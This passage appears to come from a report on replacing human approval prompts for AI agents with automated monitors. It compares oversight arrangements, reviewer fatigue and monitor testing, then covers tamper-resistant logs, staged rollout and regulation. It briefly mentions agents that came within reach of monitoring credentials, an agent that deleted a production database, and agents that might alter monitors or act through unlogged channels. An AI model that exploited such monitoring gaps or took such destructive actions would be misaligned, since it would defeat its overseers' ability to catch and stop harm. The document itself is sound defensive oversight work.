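The overlap figures make it possible to compare the arrangements. For every 1,000 dangerous actions, these numbers get through:

| Oversight | Monitor covers half | Monitor covers everything |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Review alone | 864 | 864 |
| Monitoring alone | 555 | 110 |
| Both | 484 | 104 |

When both layers are in place and the monitor covers half of the 1,000 dangerous actions, people are the only check on the other 500. They stop 68 of these and let 432 through. Of the 500 that the monitor covers, 52 get past both layers, so 484 dangerous actions get through in total.

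When the monitor covers half of the activity, keeping review stops 71 more actions than monitoring alone, and 68 of those are outside the monitor's coverage. A company that knows which activity its monitor doesn't cover could keep approval prompts only for that activity and still stop those 68. When the monitor covers all activity, keeping review stops only about six more actions.

A changeover takes time, so the order also determines how long each arrangement lasts. Suppose the changeover has three phases, each with 1,000 dangerous actions. No monitor works in phase one, the monitor can cover half of the activity in phase two, and it can cover all of it in phase three. The table shows the total number of dangerous actions that get through. The last column replaces the testers' 13.6% with the 75.8% from the best approval prompt and assumes that people and the monitor fail independently.

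| Order | With typical prompts | With careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Remove review at the start | 1,000 + 555 + 110 = 1,665 | 1,000 + 555 + 110 = 1,665 |
| Swap as soon as the monitor covers half | 864 + 555 + 110 = 1,529 | 242 + 555 + 110 = 907 |
| Swap only once the monitor covers everything | 864 + 864 + 110 = 1,838 | 242 + 242 + 110 = 594 |
| Run both in phase two, then drop review | 864 + 484 + 110 = 1,458 | 242 + 134 + 110 = 486 |

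Running review and monitoring together is best in either column, but the advantage is larger when the review is careful. With typical prompts, removing review before adding monitoring lets through 14% more dangerous actions than an overlap does, compared with more than three times as many with careful review.

With typical prompts, waiting for a complete monitor is the worst choice, because a monitor with half coverage already does better than the human reviewers. With careful review, waiting is better than replacing the reviewers early, because half coverage is well below the 85% break-even point. A company that runs its partial monitor alongside review from the start of phase two doesn't need to know which case applies to it.

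The table also assumes that the monitor is ready on schedule. If a company has removed review and the monitor is late, all dangerous actions get through until it is ready. Out of every 1,000 such actions, a company that kept its typical prompts would stop 136, and one with careful review would stop 758.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives every dangerous action the same weight, regardless of severity. One of the six commands that only people blocked could matter more than dozens of the 800 if it would have deleted a production database.

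*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two serious misses by auto mode in which the agent ran exactly the command the user had requested. In one, a deployment tool also replaced the project's source code with a comment. In the other, a database update also dropped three tables. A person who saw only the commands would probably have approved both. The paper's own system blocked them because it examined each command's effects in a sandbox, where the database in the second case shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB.

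**Irreversible acts and delay.** The model assumes that an alarm is worthless unless it comes in time. In practice, a late alarm is more useful when an agent has entered wrong tax codes, which the company can restore, than when it has emailed bank details. A company should therefore estimate *s* separately for different kinds of action.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one considered 45 safe. Real people may disagree more or less, but both *r* and *m* depend on whose labels a test uses.

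The model assumes the same number of dangerous actions with or without review, but agents do more when they spend less time waiting for approval. Anthropic found that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, but this doesn't mean it takes nine times as many actions, since it previously resumed work after each approval. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more code changes. If dangerous actions also rose by 25%, monitoring alone would let through about 694 at half coverage and 138 at full coverage, still fewer than the 864 under review. Dangerous actions would have to rise by more than 56% at half coverage, or almost eightfold at full coverage, before monitoring let through as many as review. Users may also give an unsupervised agent riskier tasks, which could change the kind of harm as well as the amount.

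A clerk who approves a refund before the agent issues it can explain the decision to an auditor and learns how the agent handles refunds. Someone will need that knowledge to take over if the monitor later fails. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that overseers may lose the skills and knowledge they need, but it attributes this to overloading reviewers, so approval prompts that people click through are unlikely to preserve much knowledge. Reading selected runs each week might preserve more.

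### The case against a long overlap

As the monitor's coverage grows, an overlap stops fewer extra dangerous calls but takes just as much review time. In the hypothetical week, reviewing every call with the plainest prompts would take about 45 hours. At the testers' catch rates, review would take about 32 hours for each extra dangerous call it stopped at half coverage, and about 400 hours at full coverage. That much time could be justified to protect a production database, but not scratch files.

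Reviewers also get worse during the overlap. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts, which lowers the break-even coverage from 19% to 6%, so even a poor monitor can soon outperform a tired reviewer. Yu and colleagues found that approvals in public software projects rose with a reviewer's own experience rather than with the calendar date. The median wait for a review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 13.5 hours in the later half, which suggests a growing backlog.

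Turan simulated what fatigue might do to an approval system. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, then its catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further request until it reaches 20%. Sending 64% of actions to this reviewer let through 42% of the dangerous ones, while sending every action let through 57%. The result shows how extra prompts about harmless actions can use up the attention that a dangerous one needs, but not how quickly real people tire, because Turan built the fatigue into the model.

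A long overlap can also end with no oversight at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found automatic approval in 80 of its 290 reports. Some users had switched it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass permission checks entirely. An organisation that keeps every prompt for safety may therefore drive its staff to remove review themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same.

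People may also try less hard when they know that another check exists. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a reliable robot had already marked. The robot missed five defects near the end. People working alone found 4.2 of these on average, while people working after the robot found 3.3, even though they looked over almost all of each board. If the testers' catch rate fell by the same proportion, about 500 dangerous actions would get through an overlap at half coverage instead of 484, which is still fewer than the 555 with monitoring alone.

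Hiding the first check's result from the second checker seems to help maintain effort. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), pairs of people inspected images one after the other. The second inspectors searched for less time than the first when they could see their partner's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they could not. In both experiments, pairs found more targets than people working alone, so the second check was still useful despite some loss of effort.

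An inline monitor that acts before the reviewer also makes the reviewer's job harder, because it removes most of the dangerous actions and people tend to miss rare targets. In the hypothetical week, the reviewer would face about two dangerous calls among 10,000 instead of 20. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a baggage-screening experiment in which reducing targets from 50% to 1% of trials quadrupled the miss rate, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare. Anthropic's testers saw every dangerous command whether or not auto mode would have blocked it, so in a live overlap people might catch even less than 5% of the monitor's misses. A company can avoid this by having the reviewer decide first, without seeing the monitor's verdict, and then having the monitor check whatever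 the reviewer approved.

The overlap can also weaken the monitor. Engineers may leave gaps in its coverage because they assume approval prompts will catch whatever it misses. At the testers' catch rate, 86% of the dangerous actions in such a gap would get through.

The political scientist Scott Sagan similarly warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security through shared failures, shirking, and overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that such arguments show that the number of guards needs careful thought, but not that extra guards bring no substantial benefit. Likewise, the drawbacks of overlapping review and monitoring are good reasons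 to keep the overlap short and to concentrate review on what the monitor cannot observe, but they don't justify removing review before the monitor works.

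## Criteria for reducing review

Before a company drops approval prompts for its billing agent, it needs to know that its monitor works on that agent's actions. It can test coverage, the miss rate, the false-alarm load, the time it takes to stop a run, whether the agent can alter the monitor, whether the records are complete, and whether staff can go back to manual approval. The company should test each kind of action separately, because a monitor may work well on database changes but badly on emails.

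### Coverage and misses

A company can measure coverage by comparing the monitor's log with a record that the monitor doesn't produce, such as the database's own list of changes. If the database lists 600 changes by the agent in a week and the monitor's log contains 570 of them, coverage of database changes is 95%. The missing 30 need an explanation. If they all fall within the same ten minutes, the monitor may have been offline. If they all come from one script, the monitor probably doesn't record that script's changes. The company can then check whether coverage is above the break-even level, at which the monitor stops as many dangerous actions as the reviewers it would replace.

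OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a coverage rule that now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as OpenAI's Sol model. Since 7 August, OpenAI has also required monitoring whenever its Astra model uses tools. These requirements don't show how much of this activity is actually monitored, and OpenAI gives no coverage figure with them. Rein and Kaufman, who are outside testers, found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's monitoring as it stood in July 2026. Full coverage also takes considerable computing power, since OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

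The company should measure the monitor's miss rate on harmful cases that the monitor's developers have never seen and on replays of its own incidents. Small tests give only a rough estimate. A monitor that catches all of 60 unseen attacks probably has a true miss rate below 5%, but one that misses five of 100 could have a true miss rate of about 10%. Both estimates assume that the test cases resemble the harm the agent would actually do.

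In replays such as the one OpenAI ran before it restarted its long-running model, the agent may not attempt the same misconduct again, so a replay without misconduct doesn't show that the monitor works. A company should judge the monitor only on replays in which the agent tried the harmful action again.

Ordinary work can provide evidence too. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people judge the flagged cases to estimate false alarms, and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate misses. Harmful calls are so rare that a purely random sample would usually contain none, so it makes sense to sample risky actions more heavily and then correct for this:

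| Unflagged calls in a week | Number | Sampled | Harmful in sample | Estimated harmful in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and searches | 9,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes and messages | 968 | 484 | 3 | 6 |

Without the correction, three harmful calls in a sample of 584 would give an estimate of about 51 among all 9,968 calls, instead of six. The estimate still depends on people recognising harm. They are more likely to do so when reviewing calls afterwards than at an approval prompt, because they can see what happened next and no agent is waiting for an answer.

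The company should also repeat the tests before each switch of model, because a good result may not hold for the new one. A new model may write out less of its reasoning, as Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reports of Astra.

### Alarms that staff can handle

The time spent on false alarms is the number of false alarms multiplied by the time each one takes. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the billing agent's 10,000 harmless calls would produce 50 false alarms a week. At six minutes each, that is five hours of work, which one part-time reviewer could manage. At the 37% rate that Yang and colleagues measured on vague requests, the same calls would produce 3,700 false alarms and 370 hours of work a week, more than a billing team could manage.

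A low false-alarm rate means little by itself. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) replayed recorded runs of coding agents to test a simple monitor that looks for agents stuck in loops, rather than agents doing harm. At its strictest setting, the monitor raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures. On two other collections of runs, it raised too many alarms. A company that limited false alarms but not misses could approve a monitor like this one.

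The people who answer the alarms need testing as well. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends limiting each reviewer's workload and planting errors to check whether reviewers still notice them. If a reviewer dismisses a planted alarm, the monitor's catch rate overstates the protection.

### Stopping a run in time

A company can measure its response time with unannounced drills, including some at night. Someone triggers a realistic alarm and records how long the agent keeps working afterward. That time should be shorter than the time the agent would need to do serious damage.

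OpenAI published response-time rules after the Hugging Face attack:

- It aims to send a notification within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up concerning activity.
- The most severe alerts, such as a likely breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. Those staff can end the experiment.
- If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

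The last rule makes stopping the default. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff traced an alert to its source and let the run continue, although they were uncertain how important the alert was. If a similar alert reached the highest severity today, that uncertainty would be a reason to pause.

The 30-minute notification is a goal, and OpenAI hasn't published how often it meets that goal. The 30 minutes also start when the monitor detects the activity, which may be some time after the harmful action. Even if both steps finish on time, an hour can pass before anyone pauses the agent. An agent that makes a call every 15 seconds would make 240 calls in that hour, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did so in nine seconds. These rules suit an attack that builds up over days, as the one on Hugging Face did, but an action that does immediate damage needs an inline monitor or an approval prompt.

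At the time of its technical report, OpenAI was still building tools to halt evaluations by type of agent or task, and a system to end a run automatically if nobody responds to an alert. It was also still deciding who may pause a run and who may approve its restart. A smaller company can decide this in an afternoon, and should do so before it removes any approval prompts.

If an agent keeps working while a person considers an alarm, the person's refusal may arrive after later steps have built on the disputed one, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out. For example, if the billing agent changes a tax code, reissues the invoice and emails the customer while a clerk is still looking at the tax code, refusing the change doesn't undo the invoice or the email. The agent should wait, or at least do nothing that depends on the disputed action.

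According to the survey *Beyond Component Testing*, it is still an open research question which monitors can detect gradual drift in a long run early enough to contain it before small deviations add up to an unsafe result. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor that works on ten-step jobs will also give enough warning in an overnight run.

### A monitor and a log that the agent cannot change

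No credential within the agent's reach should let it change the monitor's settings, switch the monitor off or edit the monitor's log. This includes passwords the agent could find on the machine, since agents at OpenAI came within reach of credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a log built for this purpose. The harness, meaning the software that runs between the model's calls, writes each record to a store that the agent cannot modify. Each record also carries a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its own contents and from the previous fingerprint:

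*h*ₙ = *H*(recordₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

If someone alters record 5, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the one used in record 6. An auditor can find the break by recomputing the chain.

The design has acknowledged limits. It assumes that the harness itself is sound, and it doesn't protect against an operator who can rewrite the whole store. An agent might also act through a channel that the harness doesn't record, or flood the log with events. A company still needs to compare the log with the database's own records to find actions that were never logged.

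A log can be secure and still lack the information an investigator needs. To measure completeness, a company can pick 50 of the agent's changes at random and ask someone outside the team to determine from the log who requested each one, who approved it, when it happened and where its values came from. Completeness is the share of changes this person can fully trace.

Many existing records would not meet these criteria. Shah and Kathrotia note that the recorded runs Kekatos and colleagues replayed rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. Shah and Kathrotia propose that each record identify the person responsible, the approval used, how many times the agent has already used it, and which of the user's limits survive when the software shortens a long conversation. In one test they cite, such shortening kept only 17% of users' limits on average. If a clerk told the billing agent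 not to email a customer before Monday, the record should show whether that instruction was still in the model's context on Sunday.

Shah and Kathrotia tested their approach on 240 runs with planted faults. Their records helped locate the causes and revealed violations that ordinary logs missed. However, planted faults are easier to interpret than real incidents because the researchers know where to look. Detailed records can also leak information themselves, so the paper recommends encrypting the full text or restricting access to it.

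### A tested return to manual approval

Monitors break, and a company whose staff have forgotten how to approve actions by hand must then either stop the agent or run it unmonitored. A drill can measure how long it takes to switch approval prompts back on and whether staff can keep up with them for a full day.

Auto mode's return to prompts after repeated blocks is a published example of a fallback. Because blocks trigger it, a broken classifier that allowed everything would never bring the prompts back. A company needs a separate trigger, such as a harmless test command that the monitor should always block. If the test command gets through, the prompts return.

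Staff may also be unable to handle the old review workload, about 45 hours in the hypothetical week, especially if the agent has taken on more work since the approval prompts ended. The plan for returning to review before execution should therefore slow the agent down or limit it to urgent jobs.

### A staged sequence

With these measures, a company can reduce review in four stages:

1. Run the monitor silently. It judges every call but blocks nothing, and reviewers don't see its verdicts. The company measures coverage and false alarms, and compares the monitor's decisions with those of its staff.
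2. Let the monitor block while approvals continue. People decide first, and the monitor checks what they have approved. The company can now see how the agent reacts to a block, which silent running can't show.
3. Remove approvals for low-risk actions that are easy to reverse. The monitor continues to check them, and people read a sample afterwards.
4. Widen to other kinds of action, one at a time, as each passes the tests.

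The length of a stage should depend on the number of cases. A month is plenty for an action the agent takes 200 times a week, but it would yield only about 20 examples of one it takes five times a week. For rare actions, the company has to rely mainly on staged tests. It should also set an end date for each overlap, because reviewers get worse while they wait. If the monitor isn't ready by that date, the company can narrow the agent's work until it is.

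OpenAI took a similar approach after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI says it paused the runs in its research clusters that could execute code or reach the internet, then examined each type of work separately before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, partly to extend its monitoring, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tried smaller ones. OpenAI doesn't say in its account what results a type of work had to achieve before it could resume, so other companies can copy the order of steps but not the thresholds.

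*READY or Not* (2026) gives a method for calculating how much review to keep. It divides an agent's outputs between automatic acceptance and human review to reach a target reliability at the lowest cost. A company that hasn't measured how well its reviewers perform has to assume a figure. If it assumed the 75.8% catch rate from the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, but its staff caught only 13.6%, the remaining review would look far more protective than it is. The method doesn't specify how to monitor the agent afterwards or when to test it again.

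### Reviews that should stay

Some reviews are worth keeping even when the monitor passes every test. People read plans more carefully than permission prompts, judging by how often Claude Code's users reject each, and reviewing one plan can prevent many bad tool calls. Reviews of code, tools and permissions should also stay, since they find dangers that a monitor can't detect or would detect only when the agent encounters them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* likewise presents testing, sandboxes, blocking and monitoring as layers to use together.

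For individual actions, Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* provides a useful way to sort them. It considers three things:

- **Stakes.** Handling financial data or altering critical systems is high-stakes, while scheduling and summarising are low-stakes.
- **Reversibility.** Payments, deletions and sent messages are irreversible. Work in a sandbox is reversible.
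- **Affordances**, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers earlier sessions can fail in less predictable ways than one with a fixed procedure.

Partnership on AI uses these factors to decide how much automated detection an agent needs, but they also suggest which actions a person should still approve. Irreversible, high-stakes actions should keep requiring approval, because neither an alarm nor a later improvement to the monitor can undo the damage. Changes to production systems should too, since one mistake can affect every customer. The framework gives no scores or cut-offs, so two companies could classify the same action differently.

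### The billing agent as an example

Suppose 1,000 of the billing agent's weekly calls change or send something, and a clerk approves each one. These are 400 notes on internal tickets, 200 tax code corrections (each to a single account), 200 reissued invoices and 200 emails to customers. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a company would have to choose its own.

| Criterion | Threshold for removing an approval | Result that brings it back |
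|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 99% of this kind of action appears in the monitor's log | Under 97% in any week, or a tool that is missing altogether |
| Miss rate | At most five misses in 100 unseen cases, and none in replayed incidents | Six or more misses in a monthly set of 50 new cases |
| False-alarm load | At most 70 alarms of all kinds a week, or seven hours at six minutes each | Alarms unread after one working day, two weeks in a row |
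| Time to stop | The agent pauses at once, and a person answers within 30 minutes in nine of ten drills | Two failed drills in a row |
| Protection from the agent | No credential within its reach can change the monitor or its log | Any credential that can |
| Records | An outsider can trace all 50 sampled changes | Two or more that nobody can trace |
| Return to approval | Prompts are back within ten minutes, and staff cope for a day | A failed drill |

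Five misses in 100 could mean a true miss rate of about 10%. With 99% coverage, the monitor would then catch about 89% of dangerous actions (0.99 × 0.90). That is better than the 75.8% that volunteers caught with the best approval prompt, so the company could justify the change even if its clerks were as careful as the volunteers.

The monthly limit of six misses allows for chance variation. A monitor with a true miss rate of 5% would reach it in about 4% of months, while one that had deteriorated to 20% would reach it in about 95%. A limit of one miss would bring the approvals back in most months even if the miss rate were still 5%.

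At stage three, the company stops requiring approval for changes to internal notes and single tax codes, because the database keeps the old values. The clerk's prompts fall from 1,000 a week to 400. At 33 seconds each, the time for the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the clerk spends under four hours a week on them instead of about nine.

Stage four is harder because a sent email can't be undone. The company might still drop approval for emails that use a fixed template and go to the address in the customer's record, and for reissued invoices whose pre-tax total is unchanged. If 360 of the remaining 400 actions meet those conditions, the clerk could spend five minutes on each of the other 40 and finish in under three and a half hours. Refunds, emails to new addresses and any script that touches more than one account, such as the one that changes 4,000 tax codes, would always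 need a person's approval.

One serious failure should override the statistics. If the agent sends a customer's bank details to a stranger, the company should require approval for all emails again that day, even if the monitor is within every limit. For smaller problems, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists several remedies besides more human review, including recalibrating the monitor, adding a fixed rule or narrowing what the agent may do. If there is a gap in the monitoring of one tool, for instance, only that tool needs approval prompts. When the company introduces a new model or tool, it should return the affected actions to stage two until it has repeated the tests.

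### What laws and guidance ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, override its output and stop it. An agent that repairs invoices would probably not count as high-risk, but one that assesses people's creditworthiness would.

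The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company with a high-risk agent should check the consolidated text of the Act for the date that now applies.

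Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, where two people usually have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. *Article 14 at runtime*, a user's post on a Commission discussion site that promotes an open-source tool, argues that oversight of agents still has to produce evidence for every consequential action. In its example, an agent has permission to read, export and delete data, and each call looks acceptable by itself. One commenter replied that the company should first have to justify giving the agent all three permissions together. Evidence for each action and a justification for the combined permissions would both help an auditor, but Article 14 doesn't explicitly require either. *Beyond Component Testing* found few papers on regulation that contribute a runtime monitor, and it treats how a monitor's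 records relate to a legal claim as an open question.

In the United States, the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends that organisations monitor AI systems in production and be able to override or deactivate them. Each organisation decides how much risk to accept. In 2026, NIST began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which includes work on their security and identity.

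More specific American standards may follow. Reuters reported in December 2026 that minimum standards for internal controls at six large technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are due by 31 January 2027. The standards have not yet appeared, so it is unclear whether they will cover agent monitoring. They come from the companies' voluntary commitments and would not bind a business that only uses an agent.

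Singapore's framework and Amazon's guidance are closer to what a company needs to decide which approval prompts to remove. Amazon recommends using fixed rules to decide which actions need approval. A language model's assessment can be an extra input, but the rules must check it again because planted text could cause the model to rate a dangerous request as low-risk. Auto mode uses a model for a similar decision, but that model doesn't receive tool results.

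AWS also allows standing approvals if each covers a specific command, type of value or resource and the company can audit and revoke it. Riskier actions should be ineligible for standing approval or have their approvals renewed regularly, so the billing company should renew its permission for template emails about once a month. If no reviewer answers a request in time, the system should normally block the action.

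| Text | Status | Approval by a person | Monitoring and stopping | Required catch rate or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, for high-risk systems | Two people for most remote biometric matches | People must be able to monitor, override and stop | None |
| NIST's risk framework | Voluntary | Left to the organisation | Monitor in production, and be able to deactivate | None |
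| Singapore's framework | Voluntary | At chosen checkpoints and on unusual behaviour | Response depends on the severity of the alert | None |
| AWS's guidance | A supplier's advice | Depends on the risk of the action | Log decisions, watch for reviewer fatigue, block on timeout | None |

A company that follows all four texts would still have to decide for itself how many dangerous actions its monitor may miss. The few numbers in the texts concern other matters. Singapore's text gives a delivery route twice the median length as an example of unusual behaviour, and the AI Act requires companies using high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months.
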